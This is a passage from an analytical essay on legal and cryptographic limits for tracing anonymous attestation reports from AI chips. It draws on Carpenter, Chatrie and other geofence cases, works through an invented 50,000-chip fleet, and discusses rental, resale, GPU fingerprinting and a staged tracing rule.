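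*Carpenter* is the closest match for tracing one chip. Investigators know whose record they want, and the tracing key lets them go back through reports that nobody had reason to examine when the chip made them. By the start of day 301, a chip in the invented fleet has made 7,200 reports, which is fewer points than prosecutors had for Carpenter's phone but covers more than twice as many days.

The ruling did not set a minimum length of record for which police need a warrant. Carpenter's lawyers suggested a cutoff of 24 hours and the government suggested seven days. Prosecutors had asked a second phone company for seven days of logs, but it produced only two days' worth. In a footnote, Roberts wrote that accessing seven days of logs was a search, and that the Court did not need to decide about shorter periods.

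Anthony Kennedy dissented, objecting to an "arbitrary 6-day cutoff" that he thought was unprincipled and unworkable. Alito later quoted this objection in the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Kennedy also pointed out that police do not need a warrant for financial records, even though these can show whether someone has visited a psychiatrist or given money to a church. He overstated the cutoff, since Roberts had left shorter periods undecided, but police who wanted six days of logs still did not know whether they needed a warrant.

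### One hour around a bank

In *Chatrie*, police knew where and when a crime had happened but had no suspect. In May 2019, a man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. He appeared to be talking on a phone as he approached. Police sent Google a *geofence warrant*, which requires a company to say which phones were inside a marked area at a given time. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

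Google handed over the data in three steps:

| Step | Area | Time window | Users | Did police get names? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within 150 metres of the credit union | 4:20 to 5:20 pm | 19 | No |
| 2 | Anywhere | 3:50 to 5:50 pm | 9 | No |
| 3 | No further locations | None | 3 | Yes |

Between steps, the police compared the users' movements with what they knew about the robbery. One of the last three users was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight afterwards.

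The circle covered about seven hectares. According to the Federalist Society, it included streets, homes, a hotel, a church and a restaurant. Google had to search all its Location History data to find the 19 users, according to an opinion on FindLaw from the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. More than 500 million people had turned the service on.

In step two, the police saw three of the nine users' trips well beyond the bank, to and from places that included homes, a school and a hospital. Leaving out the names gave these people limited protection, because a home address often identifies someone.

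In a geofence search, investigators know what happened but not who did it, so they look through innocent people's records. An opener in an ordinary group signature scheme does something similar when it opens everyone's reports to find those of one chip.

Police quickly came to rely on these warrants. Google received its first in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. If an authority could search an archive of chip reports as easily, requests might grow similarly.

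#### Why the length of the record did not matter

In 2024, a panel of Fourth Circuit judges ruled that the police had not carried out a search. According to the *Geofence Warrants Casebook Update* (2026), the panel reasoned that Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of location data to Google. Judge James Wynn dissented. The full court then reheard the case and split seven to seven on whether the police had carried out a search.

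On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a geofence warrant is a search. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes the central issue as whether obtaining a few hours of location data would count as a search, since *Carpenter* had already covered days or months.

The government had argued that two hours reveal little, because one stop at a doctor's office does not show why someone went. Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, repeated Sotomayor's point that a single trip can be private. She also wrote that the Fourth Amendment's protection had never depended on how much the police learned. In the Court's leading wiretap case, the police had recorded only 18 minutes.

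Her next argument is the most relevant to an archive of chip reports. Officials who have a complete record and know what has happened since can pick the two hours that matter most, so a short window helps investigators more than it limits them.

Kagan also pointed out that a time limit would be easy to get around. If police could get six hours of data without a warrant, they might ask for 6 am to noon and then for 12:30 to 6:30 pm. State and federal investigators might each request their own six hours. Likewise, a regulator allowed to trace a chip for 24 hours without approval could ask again every day, and four verifiers could each request a different day.

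Judges still consider the period a warrant covers, along with the area, when deciding whether it is too broad. A chip law could likewise require approval for every trace, however short, and have the approval set the trace's first and last day. Nakanishi and Funabiki's daily tokens could enforce those dates, which the 2004 scheme's tracing key cannot.

Alito wrote the main dissent. He thought two hours of location data around a public place, from a service Chatrie had chosen to use, was far less revealing than the 127 days of records in *Carpenter*, and he would have kept the seven-day line. He conceded that this line raises awkward questions but thought the majority's ruling raised others. Under that ruling, police could still get bank records without a warrant, but it was unclear whether they could also get location data from a mobile-payment service without one. Amy Coney Barrett also dissented,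 although she accepted *Carpenter*.

### Which step exposes too many people

In *Chatrie*, the Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the Fourth Circuit. Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least steps two and three were unconstitutional. The warrant required officers only to "attempt to narrow down" the list and did not specify how. The police at first asked for further data on all 19 users, and reduced the number only because Google insisted. They did not have to go back to the magistrate at either step.

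The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had found a more basic fault with geofence warrants in *United States v. Smith* (2024), a case about the robbery of a postal driver in Mississippi. It ruled that they are always unconstitutional because they are modern *general warrants*, the kind that let British officers in colonial America search homes without naming a suspect. In the court's view, careful narrowing afterwards cannot fix this, because step one requires Google to look through every user's data before the police can name anybody.

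The Supreme Court neither adopted nor rejected this view. But Kagan wrote that her ruling cast no doubt on warrantless geofence searches in emergencies, which fits poorly with the idea that searching everyone's data is always wrong.

The reasoning in *Smith* would rule out opening the whole archive to find one chip, however few names investigators saw. Taken literally, it might also rule out tracing, because clerks searching an anonymous archive have to test every chip's reports against the key, whereas Carpenter's phone company could look up a single customer. But tracing reveals much less about bystanders. Opening a report names its signer, while a failed tracing test shows only that the report came from some other chip. A rule for chips should therefore depend on what investigators learn about each bystander, not on how many reports a computer has processed.

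#### Narrowing a search of chip reports

Suppose investigators hear that someone in the invented fleet ran a banned program between 10 and 11 pm on day 290. All 50,000 chips reported during that hour. The investigators could follow the order of steps in *Chatrie*:

1. The verifiers search that hour's reports for the program's measurement and find 60. They need no key for this, because they can read the text of every report.
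2. The opener identifies the 60 chips but keeps their names to itself. The authorities release each chip's token for day 290, again without names, and the clerks find 1,440 reports. These show that 55 chips ran the program for an hour and five ran it all day.
3. The opener names the five.

The other 49,940 chips stay anonymous, and none of their reports become linkable. To meet Jackson's objection, the investigators would need court approval before the second and third steps. They would also have to say at the start how they planned to narrow the list, for instance to chips that ran the program for more than six hours.

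Like Google in the phone location searches, the opener knows the names and decides what to release. Google was a private company that needed to keep its customers, and it objected when the police asked for too much. A government opener might have less reason to object, so a chip law would have to assign that job to someone else.

It may also be better to reverse the second and third steps for chips. Leaving names until last makes sense if the name is the most sensitive fact, as it often is for a person near a crime scene. A large cloud company may not mind officials knowing that it owns a certain chip but may mind a great deal if they see a day of its activity. Officials could open the 60 reports first and trace only the chips whose operators had no good explanation.

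#### When a court rules too late

A ruling that a search was illegal may not help the person searched. The trial judge in *Chatrie* found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment, but let prosecutors use the data because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. The Fifth Circuit let the convictions in *Smith* stand for the same reason. An operator could likewise win a case against an improper trace, but officials would still know what the trace had revealed.

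In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Verifiers of chip reports could similarly check each report and then delete it, leaving the operator with the only copy. But an operator with something to hide could then withhold its copies.

### Where the comparison with phones fails

The justices in the majority were protecting people's private lives. Roberts wrote that a location record can reveal someone's family, political, professional, religious and sexual associations. A chip in a data centre has no such associations, so the people with the best claim to similar protection are probably individuals who rent a chip and whose working habits show up in its reports.

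Companies have weaker claims over their records. Alito (2018), in *Carpenter v. United States*, lists agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the workplace safety regulator, that can order companies to produce documents. He notes that courts judge these orders by a less demanding standard than warrants. The Supreme Court majority agreed that most orders for documents would still not require probable cause.

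Regulated equipment gets even less protection. In his *Chatrie* dissent, Alito cites a 1987 ruling that upheld a scheme against car theft and found that inspectors do not need a warrant in "pervasively regulated industries". A government could argue that checking AI chips for smuggling is much the same, especially if operators accepted the checks in return for an export licence. Courts might not agree, since few industries are so heavily regulated.

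Chip operators also hand over their reports more deliberately than phone users hand over location data. Under the *third-party doctrine*, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. Roberts refused to apply this to phone logs because a phone is indispensable in modern life and creates the logs automatically. Kagan extended that reasoning to Location History, which Google had repeatedly urged people to turn on. But a chip signs a report so that a verifier can read it. An operator could reply that it agreed to send individual anonymous reports, not to have them linked into a history, and that the law required it to send them.

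Neil Gorsuch's opinion in *Chatrie*, which no other justice joined, might help companies more. He agreed that the police had carried out a search, but he reasoned that the data was Chatrie's property. Chatrie could edit, export and delete it, and Google had promised to protect it. A company could make that argument without claiming personal privacy. But it would need a contract that treated the reports as its property, and a verifier could hardly let operators edit or delete reports that might be evidence against them.

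Foreign operators may have no Fourth Amendment protection. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that the amendment does not apply when American agents search property abroad that belongs to a foreigner without significant ties to the United States. Roberts also wrote that the Court did not consider methods of collecting information for foreign affairs or national security in *Carpenter*. The Chip Security Act is about exported chips, so many of the operators it affects could lack this protection.

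### Other reasons to keep searches narrow

Operators without a strong constitutional claim can still argue that a broad search would expose trade secrets, which are valuable to competitors whether the operator is in the US or abroad. National security is another reason to avoid broad searches. If investigators link the reports of a defence contractor's chips while looking for a smuggler, they create a record that a foreign spy could steal. Under a treaty, a state would be very unlikely to let inspectors map its military computing just to clear one chip.

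Legislators could act on these reasons without waiting for a court. They might borrow the standard that prosecutors met in *Carpenter*, which requires "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records are relevant to an investigation. The justices found this too weak for records of a person's movements, but it could suit a short trace of a company's chip. It would still be stricter than the Chip Security Act amendment, which would let officials require information without suspecting anyone.

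Secrecy is a weaker basis for limiting searches than personal privacy, because a government can offer to keep the records confidential. That offer might satisfy a company that worries only about competitors, but not a person who objects to the government itself seeing the records. The offer is much less reassuring if the searcher is a rival, such as another state under a treaty or a verifier that also sells cloud computing.

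## One suspicious chip report under each design

On day 301, one chip in the invented fleet sends a suspicious report. What the authorities can then learn about that chip, and about the other 49,999, depends on how the chips sign. The counts below assume the following:

- All 50,000 chips run all year and send one report an hour. Nobody loses or deletes any reports.
- Each chip sends six reports a day to each of the four verifiers.
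- The authority acts on day 301, and a trace from that date covers the whole day.
- The suspect chip keeps reporting as usual.
- For opening by message, 0.1% of all reports contain the approved statement, including the suspicious one. The 0.1% is an invented figure.
- The authority uses only the power named in each row and keeps no keys secretly.

A report counts as exposed if someone other than its operator learns which chip signed it, or which other reports came from the same chip. The totals include the suspicious report and run to the end of day 365.

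| What happens | Reports exposed | Chips named | Does it reach next year's reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the suspicious report | 1 | 1 | No |
| Opening the year's archive | 438,000,000 | 50,000 | No |
| Opening every report with the approved statement | 438,000 | 50 to 50,000 | Yes, those with the statement |
| Opening a bifurcated signature | 1 if it met the condition, otherwise 0 | 1 or 0 | No |
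| Accountable tracing, chips marked for the year | 8,760 per marked chip | Marked chips only | Only if marked again |
| Unlimited trace | 8,760 | 1 | Yes, all of the chip's |
| Trace at one verifier, all year | 2,190 | 1 | Only with a new release |
| Publishing a weekly seed, as for cars | 1,704 | 0 | Yes, until certificates run out |
| Trace from day 301 | 1,560 | 1 | Only with a new release |
| Trace from day 301 at one verifier | 390 | 1 | Only with a new release |
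| Nymble-style block at one verifier | At most 6 | 0 | No |
| Exclusion under EPID, random bases | 0 | 0 | No |
| Named record, no anonymity | 438,000,000 | 50,000 | Yes, everyone's |

Lacan would produce the unlimited trace automatically if the report broke a contract. PEReDi's committee could stop at one report or decide separately to trace the chip. The weekly seed exposes 144 more reports than a trace from day 301, because the seed covers all seven days of the week and day 301 is the last.

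The date limit removes 82% of the chip's reports from the trace, while the one-verifier limit removes 75%. The date limit removes that many only because the suspicious report came late in the year. If it had come on day 31, a trace from that day would have exposed 8,040 reports, and the date limit would have removed only 8%.

The count for opening by message also doesn't show how many operators would be named. The 438,000 reports could come from 50 chips that made the statement every hour, all belonging to one operator. Or they could include eight or nine from every chip in the fleet, in which case the opener would name all 200 operators.

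### Several customers on one chip

These counts treat each chip as having one user, but many AI chips are for rent. According to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, customers can reserve GPU machines for 1 to 14 days, or for whole weeks up to 182 days. Shortly before a reservation ends, AWS shuts down whatever is still running and cleans up the machines for the next customer.

Suppose the suspect chip goes to a new customer every 14 days, starting on day 1. The 22nd customer has it from day 295 to day 308 and is responsible for the suspicious report. An unlimited trace would cover 27 customers, 26 of whom had nothing to do with the report.

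A trace from day 301 would do better, but it would still cover the wrong period. Only 192 of its 1,560 reports would belong to the suspected customer, and the rest would belong to the next five customers. It would also miss 144 reports from the first six days of the suspect's rental. The right window would be days 295 to 308, which contain all 336 of the suspect's reports and no one else's.

Investigators need the cloud provider's rental records to find that window, because opening a report identifies only the chip. Ansari notes that each provider's records cover only its own rentals, and that chips companies run on their own premises are not covered.

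Customers can also share a chip at the same time. An NVIDIA feature divides one GPU into as many as seven parts, each with its own memory and processing cores. A provider could rent out the seven parts by day and recombine them at night for one large job. If the chip signs a single report for all seven parts, a trace exposes seven customers' activity, and a high utilisation figure does not show which customer was busy.

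It is unclear whether such a chip can also run in the protected mode that NVIDIA's signed reports were built for. NVIDIA's product page advertises the combination for its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. But in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a user could not get it to work, and someone replied that it "is not currently supported".

Resale causes a similar problem over a longer period. Suppose the chip's first owner sold it at the start of day 200. Of the year's 8,760 reports, 4,776 belong to the seller, so an unlimited trace of the buyer would mostly expose the seller. If investigators open a report from day 150 and look up the chip in a register of current owners, they will accuse the buyer of something the seller did.

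A register with the date of each sale would prevent that mistake. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, suggested that the Bureau of Industry and Security require companies to notify it when controlled chips change owners. But officials would then have a record of who owned every chip and when, even for chips nobody suspects. Giving the chip a new certificate at each sale would protect the seller when investigators trace the buyer, but they would still need the sale date to know whom to ask about an old report.

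### When tracing one chip reveals its neighbours

The chips in a training run start, stop and change software together, so a trace of one may reveal much about the rest.

The best evidence comes from cloud platforms, where tenants often keep the number of machines in each job private. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) identified which GPUs belonged to the same job from network traffic records alone. Its program first groups GPUs that exchange data. It then merges groups that occupy exactly the same machines, because traffic inside a machine never reaches the network switches. With one minute of records, it identified every training job correctly. It also reconstructed the timing of the training steps with an error below 0.3%.

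Jiang and colleagues had the platform provider's view of the network. A verifier that receives one report an hour would see far less, so extending their result to chip reports is an inference. But some proposed reports would list the other chips a chip works with, which would give verifiers much the same information directly.

Even without such a list, the software measurement could expose the neighbours. Suppose the suspect chip's operator runs its own unusual software on all 250 of its chips. A verifier traces the suspect chip from day 301 and finds that software's measurement in the chip's 390 reports. It then searches its archive for the same measurement and finds 97,500 reports. The signatures still don't show which chip sent each report, but the verifier now knows they all came from this operator, and it can count the chips and see when they were busy.

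The design could reduce this leak by telling verifiers only that the software was on the approved list and encrypting the exact measurement for the opener. Chips could also report at a random minute within the hour, which would hide some of their coordination. But hiding the measurement from verifiers would also make it harder for them to spot a suspicious report.

Some chips may not be able to report separately. NVIDIA offers a mode that protects eight GPUs and four switches inside one virtual machine and measures the configuration of both. Intel (2026) describes a service that checks a virtual machine and its GPUs in one procedure. A talk at the CC Summit (2026), a conference on protected computing, covered treating dozens of GPUs, processors and switches in one rack as a single trusted system.

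If eight chips signed one report as a group, opening it would expose all eight, and an unlimited trace would cover 70,080 hours of chip activity. This would do little harm if one customer rented the whole group. But in another NVIDIA mode, each virtual machine gets one GPU, and NVIDIA now lets several such machines run on the same server. Different customers may then be using chips on the same server, so investigators should not assume that one suspicious chip makes the whole server suspicious.

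### When someone else has the chip's key

An anonymous signature proves that someone used a valid key. If a thief has copied the key, opening and tracing will both point to the innocent owner's chip. Tee and Happel warn that people with physical access to a GPU might be able to extract its keys.

A short trace might help the owner. A chip should make 24 reports a day, so if a one-day trace finds 40, there are probably two signers, which opening one report could not show. Physical evidence could also help. Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because nobody can make it completely tamper-proof. But if the thief left no mark and used the key only while the real chip was off, the owner would have neither kind of evidence.

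#### Fingerprints as a second check

Small manufacturing differences make each GPU behave slightly differently, and Tee and Happel propose using these differences in place of a key. Before a chip is sold, a server records how it responds to many random numbers, called seeds. Later, the server sends the chip an unused seed. The chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms a fingerprint that depends on both the chip and the seed. Someone who had copied only the key could not produce this fingerprint unless they could simulate the chip.

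Tee and Happel tested 24 H200 GPUs. They identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time from one run, which took about 2.9 seconds, and every time when they used the better match from two runs. But with so few chips, the true error rate for two runs could be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, one check of the invented fleet of 50,000 chips would produce 750 mistakes, and recognising a chip among 50,000 is harder than among 24. They also leave open whether the fingerprints survive years of use and whether an attacker could imitate them.

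Other experiments support the basic idea on even fewer chips. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, measured how long each processing unit takes to fetch data from a shared memory cache. Two GPUs of the same model had almost the same average, 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but their patterns across the units differed enough for a program to tell the GPUs apart every time. Each pattern was unchanged after an hour at full load. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, found that a similar pattern stayed stable for six hours, although the GPUs they told apart were different products.

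The fingerprint could clear an innocent owner only if it were part of the suspicious report, because testing the accused chip a week later would show only that the owner still has it. But if every report contained a fingerprint, anyone with the registration records could identify the signer without the opener. To prevent this, the chip could encrypt the fingerprint so that only the opener could read it. Verifiers could not check the fingerprint when the report arrived, but an accused operator could demand a check after the opening. This design is an inference, and nobody appears to have built it.

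Alpay and Alpay's fingerprinting method needs no special access, so customers could also use it to record a rented GPU's fingerprint and recognise the chip in a later rental. In *DRAWNAPART*, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2026) present GPU fingerprinting as a way to detect spoofed devices, but note that websites also use fingerprinting to track people.

A less revealing check would identify only the GPU's model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes using tiny differences in how GPU models round their calculations. The check could expose a thief who used a stolen key on an ordinary computer, but not one who used it on another GPU of the same model, which would round the same way.

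### Why investigators want a history and operators fear one

Smuggling investigators have good reason to distrust a single check. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that three men staged thousands of non-working replica servers for inspectors after shipping the real ones to China. One of them allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. A signed report would be harder to fake than a sticker, but one genuine report from one chip would not have shown where the other servers were or where that chip went the next day.

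Smuggling is also common enough to justify some intrusion. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says that regulators could use location checks to detect, among other things, a chip's movements after installation. Detecting movement takes at least two reports from the same chip.

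Hidden training is also hard to prove from one reading. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that recognises training from a GPU's power draw, temperature and similar readings. The program was right 98.2% of the time but wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. If a verifier used it once on every chip in the invented fleet and none was training a model, it would raise about 1,530 false alarms.

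More readings would help if the errors were independent, because only one or two innocent chips would then fail three checks in a row. However, a chip running an unusual but lawful program would probably fail every time, so a longer record of the same readings would make an innocent operator look guiltier.

Those false alarms are also the operators' best argument. If each one led to an unlimited trace, investigators would expose 13.4 million reports from innocent chips in a year. With both limits, they would expose about 597,000, and if they opened only one report per alarm, 1,530. The gap would widen as the chips aged. An unlimited trace of a three-year-old chip covers 26,280 reports, which might span several product launches and the work of dozens of former customers. A competitor that saw those reports would still know what was in them after investigators dropped the case.

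However, investigators do not always need past records on everyone. TechRepublic's *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* relays an August 2025 Reuters report that US authorities hid tracking devices in selected shipments of AI servers to build cases against suspected smugglers. Like the GPS tracker in *Jones*, the devices recorded only chosen targets, so investigators had to suspect the right shipments before the servers left.

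### Testing a staged rule

A *staged rule* would let investigators see more only as their evidence improved. They could first open one report and question the operator. If the answer was unsatisfactory, they could ask a court for a trace limited to stated dates and verifiers. They would need new evidence to extend the trace.

With the rented chip, the stages would work like this:

1. The opener opens the suspicious report. The cloud provider's records show that the suspected customer has the chip from day 295 to day 308.
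2. The court allows a trace of those 14 days at the verifier that received the report. This exposes 84 reports, one every four hours.
3. If they point to hidden training, the court extends the trace to the other three verifiers, which adds 252 reports.

Even the full trace exposes 336 reports, fewer than the 390 in the table, and they all come from the suspected customer. They also cover the six days before anyone noticed a problem. The second stage could miss a job shorter than four hours, but a serious training run would take much longer.

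The rule also works well for false alarms. If all 1,530 customers could explain their work, the investigations would end after 1,530 openings. If a key had been stolen, a one-day trace at all four verifiers would expose about 24 genuine reports and might clear the owner.

A smuggling investigation requires a trace of earlier dates. Suppose the suspicious report is a failed location check, and the chip stops reporting the next day. A trace from day 301 onward would find almost nothing. A trace of the previous 30 days at the verifier that checks locations would expose 180 reports and could show when the chip last responded from its approved site, giving inspectors a starting point. The court should therefore be able to order a trace that covers dates before the discovery.

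The rule works worst against an offender who spreads the work out. Ansari notes that a customer can divide its computing among several providers, and that this makes programs that recognise training less accurate. Each chip might look only slightly odd, so tracing one would not justify tracing the next. Investigators would have to connect the rentals some other way, such as through payments or customer identity checks.

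Whether the limits held would depend on two details. A search for a traced chip's neighbours should count as a new search, or investigators could turn 390 reports into 97,500 without asking anyone. And finding nothing should not count as new evidence, or officials could extend every trace, much as Kagan feared police would string together short searches of phone records.

### Which limits the cryptography enforces

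Supporters of the Chip Security Act have their own answer to fears of surveillance. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That limit depends on rules. The company could read the data at any time, and Huizenga's text would let the Secretary demand it. Anonymous signatures can enforce some limits more firmly, but each one has someone who can get round it:

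| Limit | Who cannot break it | Who still can |
|---|---|---|
| Open only one report | Verifiers | The opener |
| Open only reports with an approved statement | The opener acting alone | The opener and admitter together |
| Trace only chosen days | Anyone who has only those days' tokens | A manager that keeps the chip's secret |
| End the trace | Anyone with daily tokens, once releases stop | Anyone with a 2004 tracing key or a seed |
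| Name nobody, as under EPID | Issuer, verifiers and revocation manager | Someone who extracts the chip's secret |
| Extend only on new evidence | Nobody | Whoever holds the keys |

None of the published designs covered here quite provides the trace of 390 reports. Nakanishi and Funabiki's tokens limit the dates but work at every verifier, while Nymble's tickets are limited to one website but work only until midnight. A designer could limit both the dates and the verifier by computing each day's public number, h, from a hash of the date and the verifier's name. The token h^x would then match only the chip's reports to that verifier on that day, so tracing the chip at one verifier from day 301 would take 65 tokens.

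A committee could hold x in shares, as PEReDi's authorities hold their key, so that the manager can't calculate tokens alone. Suppose x is 3 and the shares are points on the line 3 + 2i, so the first two members have 5 and 7. The first calculates h^5 and the second h^7. Squaring the first result and dividing by the second gives h^10 / h^7 = h^3, which is the token. The two members must cooperate again to get the token for a different day or verifier.

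This combination is an inference and would need its own security proof. The chip would also have to generate x itself, since a manufacturer that kept a copy could issue tokens alone, and prove that it had divided x correctly. If the combination worked, a court order for 14 days at one verifier would correspond to exactly 14 tokens. One honest court official on the committee could count them, as long as no quorum could form without that official.

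The committee would still have to judge whether the evidence was new and whether it was good enough. It also could not take back what a token had already revealed.
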